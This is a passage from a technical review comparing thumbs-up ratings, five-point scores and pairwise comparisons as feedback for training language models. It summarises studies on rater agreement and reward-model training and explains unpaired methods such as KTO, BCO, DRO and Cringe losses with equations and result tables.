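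Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, so the five-point scale was too coarse to record some differences that people could see. A thumbs up or down rating loses more of these differences, because a user who approves of both answers gives both a thumbs up, even if one is much better.

### Agreement between people, and with oneself

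The most careful measurement of reliability comes from machine translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) used 800 English translations of sentences from German TED talks, two for each sentence. Sixteen university students rated translations one at a time on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", and fourteen others compared the two translations of a sentence and could answer "no preference". The researchers repeated a quarter of the items to check whether raters agreed with themselves. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

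| Krippendorff's alpha | Five-point ratings | Pairwise choices |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Between raters, scores standardised for each rater | 0.28 | – |
| Between raters, after dropping inconsistent raters | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Within a rater, on repeated items | 0.40 | 0.51 |

People who compared agreed with one another no more than people who rated. Their own repeated judgments were somewhat more consistent, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). The students found comparing slightly easier than rating, at 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 meant very easy. The hard part of comparing was choosing between two similar or similarly bad translations. Raters struggled more with weighing different kinds of error and with long sentences that contained a few serious mistakes.

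Standardising means subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. This removes much of each rater's personal threshold, which comparisons cancel automatically. But it needs many ratings from each person, and users who rarely rate messages don't provide enough. The figures in the third row are less comparable than they look, because the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each format and kept eight of the sixteen people who rated responses but only five of the fourteen who compared them.

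Filtering has an even larger effect in HelpSteer2-Preference. Agreement on the raw preferences was 0.49 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure. Keeping only the three most similar judgements of each pair, and dropping the pairs on which even these were far apart, raised kappa to 0.84. Dropping the pairs without a clear overall preference raised it to 0.88, above the 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2. Removing disagreement is bound to raise agreement, so a high published figure reflects the filtering as much as the feedback format.

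Comparisons are clearly more reliable than ratings when data are collected over time, because the other response serves as the baseline. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, found that crowdworkers' ratings of individual chatbots depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because the pool of workers changed. They had to run all four of their chatbots at the same time to make the ratings comparable. Likewise, a developer who sees the thumbs-up rate fall from one month to the next cannot tell from the rate alone whether the answers got worse or the users changed.

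High agreement among judges also doesn't mean that they agree with the user. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) studied 3,608 spoken conversations about films between Amazon customers and Gunrock, a chatbot that won the 2018 Alexa Prize, a university competition. At the end of each conversation, the system asked the user to rate from one to five how likely they were to talk to it again, and 44% of the conversations received a five. An expert read 50 of the conversations rated five and gave 27 of them a four or less. In one top-rated conversation, the bot twice asked the user to repeat a film title, failed to recognise the Harry Potter series, and carried on until the user said to stop.

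Two researchers then compared 403 pairs of these conversations, judging which one would make the user more likely to come back. They agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but disagreed with the users' own ratings on about a third of the pairs. They disagreed on 45% of pairs when the users' ratings were one point apart, close to the 50% expected by chance, and on 16% when the ratings were four points apart. Liang and colleagues attribute these disagreements to noise in the ratings. Some surely are due to noise, but the researchers were guessing at someone else's experience, and a high rating from a user who enjoyed a clumsy conversation is not an error. The high kappa also comes from only two people, at least one of whom had worked on such ratings for more than a year.

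### What each format picks up in a conversation

Smith and colleagues tested which kind of judgement best distinguishes two chatbots. Their reference model was BlenderBot with 2.7 billion parameters and a minimum reply length of 20 tokens. They compared it with a copy that had no minimum, a model of similar size that was not trained on dialogue datasets, and a version with only 90 million parameters. US crowdworkers held conversations with six turns on each side. In one format, they talked to a single chatbot and marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, a paid equivalent of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. They also scored the whole conversation from 1 to 5. In two other formats, they chose between two replies at every turn or between two finished conversations.

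The table shows how often the reference model won on the question about preference.

| Reference model against | Choosing between replies | Choosing between conversations | Marking single replies | Scoring one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy without minimum length | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller version | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Model without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

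No format was best in every comparison. Choosing between replies worked very well for identifying the model without dialogue training, whose replies often made little sense in context, but it did not help distinguish the large version from the small one. The results for replies also depend on how they were counted. The researchers scored each conversation by which model had won more turns or by whether at least half the replies had earned a mark, ignoring the first turn or two. Reducing a conversation to pass or fail discards detail, which probably made the single marks perform worse.

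The first row needs care because a format scores well in these figures if it favours the model the researchers expected to win. The two models differed only in the length of their replies. Workers who saw one model at a time approved of 70% of the longer replies and 71% of the shorter ones. When the models were shown side by side, workers mostly chose the longer replies. The comparison may have revealed a real advantage, or it may have made length so conspicuous that workers chose by length. In the second case, a reward model trained on these comparisons would learn to reward length. But comparisons need not favour longer replies. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the preferred and rejected responses both averaged 49.5 words.

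Whole-conversation scores also depended more on later replies than on earlier ones, so a single score at the end partly measures how the conversation ended.

Comparisons are not clearly faster or cheaper to collect than ratings of single replies. Dividing the working hours that Smith and colleagues report by the number of labels gives about 89 seconds for each choice between two replies and about 38 seconds for each reply marked alone, so the time per reply read is about the same. Both figures include the time spent chatting, and workers who chose between replies also had to write a reason. Shah and colleagues found that comparing was faster for tasks such as judging circles, but judging circles requires no reading. Bansal and colleagues also bought labels from GPT-3.5-Turbo, at about 0.6 cents per rating and 1.3 cents per comparison. Comparisons cost more partly because they requested each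 one twice, with the replies in both orders, to catch verdicts that depended on position.

### Which labels train the better reward model

In the translation study, ratings produced a better reward model than choices did. Kreutzer and colleagues trained one reward model on the students' scores by regression, which fits the scores as numbers, and another on their choices with the Bradley-Terry loss. They tested both on 1,314 new translations by measuring how well the predicted rewards tracked the number of edits that separated each translation from a human reference. The rank correlation was 0.22 for the model trained on ratings and 0.13 for the one trained on choices. Reinforcement learning raised the translation system's BLEU score, a standard measure of overlap with a reference, from 27.0 to 28.1 with the ratings model and to 27.8 with the choices model.

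The researchers attribute this to the greater reliability of standardised ratings. But in a control experiment, they repeated the training with labels that a program computed from reference translations, which removed rater noise, and the correlations were much as before, at 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for pairs. A more likely explanation is that 800 graded scores contain more information than 400 choices.

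Liang and colleagues got the opposite ordering with a different design. They trained three versions of BERT, a small language model, on the same Alexa ratings and tested them on 203 of the expert comparisons. Predicting the rating as one of five classes gave 58.1% accuracy, and predicting it as a number gave 64.0%. The third version learned from pairs of conversations, with the higher-rated one as the winner, and reached 73.0%. Because these pairs were built from the existing ratings, the result supports using a pairwise loss, not collecting pairwise labels. The test was also pairwise, which gave the third version an advantage. Subtracting one rating from the other also doesn't cancel the users' thresholds, because the two conversations in a pair usually came from different users. A real comparison, in which one person judges both conversations, would cancel them.

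The more useful result for anyone with noisy ratings is that cleaning them raised accuracy to 89.2%. The team first trained the model to tell real conversations from ones with a swapped line, then replaced each rating with the average over the 50 most similar conversations, and finally discarded the ratings that hurt predictions on 200 expert comparisons. Using those 200 comparisons to filter the ratings worked much better than adding them directly to the training data, which brought accuracy to only 74.9%.

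HelpSteer2-Preference matches the two formats most closely, because its annotators both rated and compared the same responses. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response.

| Training labels and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0% |
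| Which response won, Bradley-Terry | 91.5% |
| Which won, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |

Ratings and comparisons performed almost equally well when the comparisons included strength of preference, and combining the two worked best. A further adjustment to the combined model's weights brought its score to 94.1%. Choices without strength of preference, the kind of comparison a product usually gets from its users, scored lowest. The team had also tried converting the ratings into pairs, but the results were disappointing.

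RewardBench tests only the ranking of responses to the same prompt, so its results do not reflect the benefit of having ratings on a common scale across prompts. The regression model's scores stayed roughly within the annotators' range of 0 to 4, where each number has a meaning, while the best Bradley-Terry model's scores ranged from −33.5 to 2.7. The researchers therefore recommend the regression model for filtering training data by a fixed cut-off, and the Bradley-Terry model for reinforcement learning.

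An older experiment from Anthropic separates the form of the label from its origin. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, pretrained reward models on millions of public judgements from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia before fine-tuning them on small datasets. In the ranked version, the model learned that text $A$ beat text $B$. In the binarised version, it learned separately that $A$ was good and $B$ was bad. To keep the same pairwise loss, the team compared each text with itself under the two labels, so that "good: $A$" had to outscore "bad: $A$". Writing $u(A) = r(\text{good}: A) - r(\text{bad}: A)$, the loss for the two texts is

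$$-\log\sigma\big(u(A)\big) - \log\big(1-\sigma(u(B))\big),$$

which is exactly the binary cross-entropy of a pointwise classifier. The labels came from comparisons, but the training treated them as single-message ratings.

Binarising discards information and adds errors. For example, a decent Stack Exchange answer that lost to an excellent one is labelled "bad". However, after fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained on binary labels were on average 5 percentage points more accurate than those pretrained on rankings, and after 5,000 pairs they were 2 points more accurate. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model pretrained on rankings learns a detailed order that it must then rearrange for the new task, while a rough division into good and bad transfers more easily. A test with synthetic data supported this explanation. But four of the seven fine-tuning tasks had yes-or-no labels themselves,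 which may have favoured binary pretraining. The result suggests that large amounts of crude binary feedback could be used for a first stage of training before better labels, but not that it could replace them.

The choice of format also affects which reward model does better in the final evaluation. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices between responses. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B, then evaluated the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model on 553 prompts. When people compared the responses, Alpaca alone won 33.9% of the time, the version guided by ratings won 39.2%, and the version guided by choices won 45.1%. When people scored the responses one at a time, the version guided by ratings gained 5.0 points over Alpaca alone and the version guided by choices gained 4.3, with no real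 difference between them at this sample size.

The paper concludes that evaluations favour the format used in training. The human results support only half of this, since the version trained on choices won one evaluation and roughly tied the other. That version was also trained on nearly twice as many labels. The pattern is clearer with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, but the reward models were trained on that same judge's verdicts, so each had already been trained on the kind of verdict used in one of the two evaluations. The loss function does not explain the pattern. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and used the same loss for both reward models, the version trained on ratings still won by 46% to 42% under scoring and lost by 45% to 47.3% under comparison.

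### Repetitions with language models as judges

Newer tests of the two formats have mostly replaced the human judges with language models, which now supply much of the feedback that developers train on. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families as judges and rewrote the losing response in a pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The rewriting reversed about 35% of verdicts when the judge compared the two responses and 9% when it scored them separately. When two responses followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. These results fit the suspicion that seeing responses side by side magnifies the effect of style on judgments.

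Scores can also be stable because they barely distinguish between responses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that language models' ratings cluster near the top of the scale and shift with the random seed, so better and worse responses often tie. If a judge gives almost everything 8 out of 10, distracting features rarely change its scores, but it also misses real differences between responses.

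*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that models that contradicted themselves more often were not noticeably worse at recovering the human ranking of the texts they compared. The contradictions were mainly on close pairs. One small model could hardly decide close pairs, but its judgments on easy pairs were enough to produce a comparable ranking. The texts were school essays and reading passages, not chatbot replies. If the same holds for reward models, the share of contradictory labels in a dataset is a poor guide to how well it will train one.

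Whether people behave like these judges is uncertain. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compared models' direct judgements of pairs with the differences between their judgements of single items and found large inconsistencies. It proposes running the same protocol on people, which would provide the baseline that the 2023 experiment lacked.

### What paid annotators leave out

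In nearly all the human experiments, researchers paid or recruited people to judge every item they were shown. This removes the user's decision whether to rate at all, which shapes a product's data more than any other step. It also replaces users' own thresholds with written instructions and a labelled scale. These experiments can therefore show how well a person can rate, but not which answers would get a rating in ordinary use or from whom. Smith and colleagues add that neither crowdworkers nor experts are necessarily a chatbot's intended users, although real users may want things that the researchers do not.

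The Alexa ratings are closer to ordinary use because they came from unpaid customers judging their own conversations. But the system prompted them for each rating, and each rating covered ten turns.

Before the student experiment, Kreutzer and other colleagues had tried to improve an online shop's translations using ratings from its users. They had about 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale, covering some 70,000 product titles. Training on these ratings failed, although the same methods worked with simulated ratings of the same material, so the team blamed unreliable judgements. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) cites the case as evidence that noise in real feedback can prevent learning. The students' ratings of only 800 translations did produce an improvement. The students were fluent in both languages and had agreed to read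 every sentence, whereas a shopper may be rating the product, the price or the delivery.

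## Learning from unpaired ratings without a separate reward model

In most of the training experiments so far, researchers first trained a reward model on human labels and then used it to improve a chatbot or translation system. Since 2023, several methods have skipped the reward model and trained the policy directly on the labels. The best known method needs pairs of responses. Others need only a good or bad label on each response, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The main difficulty for these single-response methods is a constant that cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared but remains when there is only one.

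### The implicit reward

Written out in full, the ideal policy under a KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ sum to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The first term on the right, computed for the policy in training, is the implicit reward $\hat r(x,y)$. It is positive if training has made a response more likely than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less likely. Every policy therefore corresponds to a reward function, up to a constant for each prompt.

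Rafailov and colleagues used this in 2023 to devise Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). They put the implicit reward into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) gives a short version of the derivation. Training with DPO requires only the policy and the reference model, and the policy does not have to generate responses.

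With a single rating, $Z(x)$ does not cancel, and computing it exactly would mean averaging $e^{r/\beta}$ over every response the reference model might give. The methods below differ largely in what they use in place of $Z(x)$.

### KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based their loss on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. In this theory, people see an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. They become less sensitive to further changes as they move away from that point, and a loss weighs more than an equal gain. Kahneman and Tversky's formula made training numerically unstable, so Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced it with the logistic function $\sigma$, which also flattens out in both directions. The loss of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for one rated response is

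$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,[1 - \sigma(\hat r(x,y) - z)] & \text{for a thumbs up,} \\ \lambda_U\,[1 - \sigma(z - \hat r(x,y))] & \text{for a thumbs down.} \end{cases}$$

Here $z$ is the reference point, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ are the weights for desirable and undesirable examples. Training lowers the loss by moving the implicit reward of liked responses above $z$ and that of disliked responses below it.

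In theory, $z$ is $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Measuring this properly would require slow sampling, so KTO estimates it from mismatched pairs of prompts and responses. If a batch contains a question about rice, a request for a haiku and a bug report, KTO pairs the rice question with the haiku, the haiku request with the bug fix, and the bug report with the rice answer. It averages the log-ratios of these pairs, replaces a negative average with zero, and multiplies by $\beta$. The correctly matched responses would be a poor baseline because many are in the data for being unusually good or bad. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

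The reference point $z$ should discourage crude changes, such as making the rice answer more likely after every prompt. That change would also make the mismatched pairs more likely, so $z$ would rise with $\hat r$. But the training algorithm treats $z$ as a fixed number when it computes each update, so $z$ affects how strongly an example pushes the policy but not the direction of the push.

Suppose the reference point is 0.1 and both weights are 1. Answer A about rice has an implicit reward of 0.3 and gets a thumbs up. Answer B has 0.2 and gets a thumbs down. A third, much longer answer also gets a thumbs down, but training has made it far more likely, so its implicit reward is 6.0. The last two columns show how strongly KTO and ordinary cross-entropy with the same reference point push on each answer's log-probability.

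| Rating | $\hat r$ | KTO loss | KTO push | Cross-entropy push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up on A | 0.3 | 0.450 | 0.0248 | 0.0450 |
| Thumbs down on B | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.0249 | 0.0525 |
| Thumbs down on the long answer | 6.0 | 0.997 | 0.0003 | 0.0997 |

KTO gives the third rating almost no weight, while cross-entropy gives it more weight than the other two. Giving it little weight helps if the thumb was a misclick, but hurts if the policy has learned a serious mistake. Ethayarajh and colleagues recognise both possibilities and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes over the data if the model learns too little.

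The weights also decide which responses count as good overall. If a share $p$ of the people who rate a response give it a thumbs up, KTO pushes it up when

$$\lambda_D\, p > \lambda_U\,(1-p)$$

and down when the inequality is reversed. With equal weights, approval of 60% leads to a push upwards for as long as training continues. Cross-entropy instead aims for a score that matches the log-odds of approval and stops there.

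For unbalanced data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that all the good examples together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as all the bad ones. At a ratio of 1, KTO pushes down answers whose approval rate is below the overall rate. Suppose users approve of 80% of rated role-play answers and 40% of rated coding answers, with equally many ratings of each. The overall rate is then 60%, so KTO pushes down a coding answer with 50% approval, even though that is above average for coding. Because probabilities must sum to 1, pushing down the rated answers to a prompt makes other answers more likely, including ones nobody has rated.

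Despite the name, the usual settings leave out loss aversion, Kahneman and Tversky's best-known finding. The default settings weight gains and losses equally, and the recommended range favours gains, although the paper suggests favouring losses for tasks such as preventing toxic output. The paper also expresses doubt that people value text as they value money. The experiments therefore test the loss function and provide little evidence about the psychology behind it.

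### BCO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from the pointwise classifier instead. In Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO), the classifier's score before it becomes a probability, called the logit, is the implicit reward minus a shift $\delta$. The loss is cross-entropy with an extra weight on the thumbs down:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y) - \delta) & \text{for a thumbs up,} \\ -w(x) \log \sigma(\delta - \hat r(x,y)) & \text{for a thumbs down.} \end{cases}$$

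To see how this relates to DPO, ignore $w$ and take a liked and a disliked response to the same prompt. Let $s$ and $t$ be their logits. The two cross-entropy losses add up to the logarithm of

$$(1+e^{-s})(1+e^{t}) = 1 + e^{-(s-t)} + e^{-s} + e^{t}.$$

The DPO loss is the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right. The classifier's loss is therefore always larger than DPO's, so a small classifier loss guarantees a small DPO loss. The sum of the other two terms, $e^{-s}+e^{t}$, is smallest when $\delta$ lies halfway between the two implicit rewards. BCO approximates this by setting $\delta$ halfway between the running averages of the implicit rewards for liked and disliked responses.

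This explains only part of why single labels work. For answers A and B, the DPO loss is 0.64, while the classifier's loss is 1.34 even with the best possible shift. The two losses become close only after training has moved the rewards far apart. The argument also depends on the liked and disliked responses answering the same prompts, which may not be true of user ratings.

The weight $w(x)$ is meant to correct this. Jung and colleagues train a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the response got a thumbs up, and set $w$ to the predicted odds. If one in ten rated coding answers gets a thumbs up, each thumbs down on a coding prompt counts one ninth as much as a thumbs up. Thumbs up and thumbs down then have equal total weight among coding prompts, and likewise among role-play prompts. This is another form of balancing by topic, so it also removes real differences in quality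 between topics. That matters less here than in data selection, because the ideal policy depends only on differences between responses to the same prompt.

### DRO

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) estimates the missing constant separately for each prompt. Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, write $V(x)$ for $\beta \log Z(x)$ and minimise

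$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(r - V(x) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\Big)^2.$$

The rating $r$ can be any number. In the simplest case, a thumbs up is 1 and a thumbs down is 0. A second network learns $V(x)$, roughly the rating to expect for prompt $x$, while the policy learns to fit the difference, $r - V(x)$. If $V(x)$ is 0.9, the difference is only 0.1 for a thumbs up but −0.9 for a thumbs down. When users rate an entire topic strictly, $V$ can be lower for those prompts, so that their strictness doesn't reduce the probability of every answer.

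Richemond and colleagues prove that the ideal policy and the ideal $V$ are the only joint solution if the data cover every response the reference model could give to each prompt. An ordinary chat log has only one response per prompt, so a sufficiently flexible value network could memorise each rating as $V(x)$, reducing the loss to zero while the policy stayed the same as the reference model. DRO can learn from such a log only if the network has to generalise across similar prompts.

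### The Cringe losses

The Cringe losses work on individual tokens and do not use a reference model or an implicit reward. For a good response, Binary Cringe simply raises its probability, as supervised fine-tuning does. For a bad one, it compares each token with an alternative drawn from the model's own most likely tokens at that position. Let $s_t$ be the model's score for the bad token and $s_t^*$ its score for the alternative. With $\gamma$ setting the strength of the penalty, the loss for one good response $y^+$ and one bad response is

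$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bin}} = -\log \pi(y^+ \mid x^+) - \gamma \sum_t \log \frac{e^{s_t^*}}{e^{s_t^*} + e^{s_t}}.$$

The alternative matters because lowering the probability of a bad token without specifying a replacement can make rare or nonsensical tokens more likely.

Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*, extended this loss to pairs by multiplying it by a gate:

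$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Pair}} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{b - M}{T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bin}}, \qquad M = \log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \log \pi(y_r \mid x).$$

The gate closes as the preferred response becomes much more likely than the rejected one, so training concentrates on pairs where the preferred response does not yet have a clear lead. The constant $b$ sets the lead at which the gate is half closed, and $T$ sets how gradually it closes.

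### What the training comparisons found

To compare KTO with DPO, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one good and one bad example. In one experiment, they trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, on UltraFeedback. In another run, they trained with KTO on only one of the two responses to each prompt, which halved the data.

| Test | Before | DPO | KTO, split pairs | KTO, one response per prompt |
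|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 39.0 | 40.0 | 53.5 | 50.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 46.3 | 44.1 | 52.6 | 49.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 57.2 | 58.2 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 30.1 | 30.1 | 30.9 | 30.7 |
| TyDi QA (questions in many languages) | 36.3 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 37.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 6.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 11.6 |

KTO did much better in mathematics and reasoning, but the version with split pairs did worse on TyDi QA. DPO barely improved on the starting model, so some of the gap may come from a weak DPO run. In earlier tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO and DPO performed about equally well after supervised fine-tuning. Without that stage, KTO was significantly better for the 7 and 30 billion parameter Llama models, and there was no significant difference for the Pythia models. DPO without fine-tuning tended to produce long,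 rambling answers.

People also preferred KTO's replies. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with KTO and with DPO on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and had annotators compare each model's replies with those in the dataset on 214 prompts. The KTO model won significantly more often, 72.9% of the time against 62.1% for the DPO model. When GPT-4 judged a larger set, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%. Using only one response per prompt cut the training data by 72%, and KTO still won 63.1% of the time, although this lead over DPO was within the margin of error.

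KTO also worked with unbalanced data. With 90% of the good examples randomly discarded and the weight of the rest raised to 13.3, a Llama-7B model trained with KTO still outperformed one trained with DPO on all the pairs. So KTO does not require a good counterpart for every bad example.

Jung and colleagues found KTO less reliable. On Anthropic-HH, a dataset of crowdworkers' preferences, KTO achieved only about half of DPO's improvement, while the classifier loss with the shift was roughly as good as DPO. They then converted UltraFeedback's helpfulness scores into thumbs, counting a 5 as a thumbs up and anything lower as a thumbs down. Each dataset contained one chatbot's responses, so good and bad ratings came from different mixes of tasks. KTO failed to improve StableLM-2, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, on two of three such datasets, while BCO improved it on all three. StableLM's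 win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses was 12.2% with plain cross-entropy, 13.8% with the shift added, 14.8% with the prompt weights added, and 16.2% with both.

In another test, Jung and colleagues took most of the good examples from one task and most of the bad ones from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of label, KTO and the version of BCO without prompt weights made the model worse than before on the task that supplied the bad examples. Full BCO still improved the model on that task. This harm is expected when a method treats a topic's low ratings as evidence against every answer in that topic. KTO's poor results may also be partly due to a low learning rate. They used a fifth of the rate that KTO's inventors recommend for 8-billion-parameter models, although smaller models may need lower rates.

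DRO beat KTO in 63.4% of comparisons with a 770-million-parameter T5 model and in 57.5% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Both models were trained on UltraFeedback, and Google's PaLM 2 judged the comparisons. But DRO was given the full numerical scores, while KTO was given only labels showing whether each score was above the batch average. Comparing two versions of DRO better isolates the effect of its value network. Replacing the network's separate values with a single value for each batch lowered DRO's win rate against the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%. That was still higher than KTO's 67.5%, so the numerical scores may account for much of DRO's lead.

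The Cringe losses worked clearly better with pairs than with unpaired labels. Xu and colleagues trained Llama-7B on human preferences from AlpacaFarm, a benchmark for following instructions, and used another language model to compare the trained model's responses with those of an older OpenAI model. For Binary Cringe, they labelled the preferred response in each pair good and the other bad.

| Method | Win rate after one round | Win rate after two rounds |
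|---|---|---|
| Binary Cringe | 45.9% | 47.7% |
| Pairwise Cringe with an on-off gate | 47.8% | 49.9% |
| DPO | 50.2% | 53.6% |
| Pairwise Cringe with a gradual gate | 52.0% | 54.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning alone reached 36.7%, so binary labels provided most of the improvement. In the first round, switching from binary labels to pairs with an on-off gate added 1.9 points, and making the gate gradual added another 4.2. KTO's loss also weakens gradually once an example is far from the reference point, which may be why KTO, unlike Binary Cringe, did not trail DPO. The second round used a separate reward model to label new responses, so only the first round tests learning without one.

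### Where the thumbs came from

None of these experiments used thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from chatbot users. Most of the good and bad labels came from annotators' preferences, GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback, or a program. The exception is SHP, a dataset of preferences based on Reddit users' votes, which Ethayarajh and colleagues combined with Anthropic-HH and OpenAssistant to train the Llama and Pythia models. Splitting a preference pair into one good and one bad example, like the binarising in Anthropic's experiment, labels some decent responses "bad" that a user who saw them alone might have liked. Outside SHP, annotators or a model followed set instructions to judge the responses they were given, instead of choosing what to rate.

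KTO's result with 90% of the good examples missing is therefore limited evidence about ratings from real users, because the researchers discarded examples at random and the remaining ones were still typical of good responses. Users choose what to rate. If they send hearts mainly for jokes and thumbs down mainly for long wrong answers, changing the weights will correct the totals but not the content. Jung and colleagues come closer to real use by letting good and bad ratings come from different prompts. But their correction assumes that the imbalance depends only on the prompt, so it cannot fix a tendency to rate particular kinds of answer.

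### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Direct density ratio optimisation, which Higuchi and Suzuki proposed in 2025, does not assume that people's preferences follow a formula such as Bradley-Terry. It treats liked and disliked responses as samples from two distributions and trains the policy to match the first. The method relies on the ratio between the two distributions, which made training unstable because the ratio becomes infinite for any response that appears among the disliked but never among the liked.

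Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, instead compare the liked responses with all responses. If raters like a share $\alpha$ of the reference model's responses to a prompt, then by Bayes' rule the target is

$$\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{\Pr(\text{liked} \mid x, y)}{\alpha}.$$

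This ratio cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, so if raters like half of all responses, a response that everyone likes becomes only twice as probable. Takahashi and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the distribution of liked responses as the data grow. But the method uses one $\alpha$ for all prompts and assumes that the liked and disliked examples come from the same mix of prompts. If approval varies by topic, the offset between topics reappears as an error in $\alpha$.

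*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) applies binary labels to personalisation without asking anyone for a rating. It treats texts that a user wrote as positive examples and texts by other users as negative ones. But users have a lot in common, so a model that learns to avoid other people's product reviews may also learn to avoid mentioning the product.

Their method, C-BPO, borrows a correction from positive-unlabelled learning. Let $\ell_+$ and $\ell_-$ be the BCO losses for a positive and a negative label, without the prompt weight, and let $\rho$ be the estimated overlap between the user and everyone else. The method minimises

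$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}[\ell_+] + \frac{1}{1-\rho}\max\big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell_-] - \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}[\ell_-]\big\}.$$

The first term makes the user's own texts more likely, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}[\ell_-]$ makes other people's texts less likely. Subtracting $\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{own}}[\ell_-]$ removes the part of that penalty that falls on shared features. The maximum keeps the corrected penalty from becoming negative, which would encourage overfitting. The fraction in front restores the penalty's scale. With $\rho = 0$, the correction disappears. The shift $\delta$ uses separate running averages for the two groups of texts, so it does not drift when other users supply most of the data.

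Ma and colleagues tested the method on five writing tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct and scored the outputs with ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the output shares with what the user actually wrote.

| Task | Fine-tuning on the user's texts | KTO | BCO | C-BPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 0.378 | 0.370 | 0.373 | 0.398 |
| Reviews | 0.319 | 0.298 | 0.315 | 0.353 |
| Writing on a topic | 0.278 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.291 |
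| News headlines | 0.203 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 0.215 |
| Titles of papers | 0.510 | 0.491 | 0.507 | 0.539 |

KTO and BCO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all five tasks, so uncorrected negative labels were worse than none. With the correction, negative labels were better than none. In line with the explanation, users whose histories resembled other people's needed a larger $\rho$. The theory behind the correction fits only loosely, because it requires the unlabelled group to contain real positive examples, and other people's texts contain none of the user's own. This makes $\rho$ an empirical setting rather than a true proportion. Ma and colleagues have not yet tested the method on dialogue, and it needs access to other users' raw texts, which raises privacy problems.

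### When developers choose unpaired methods

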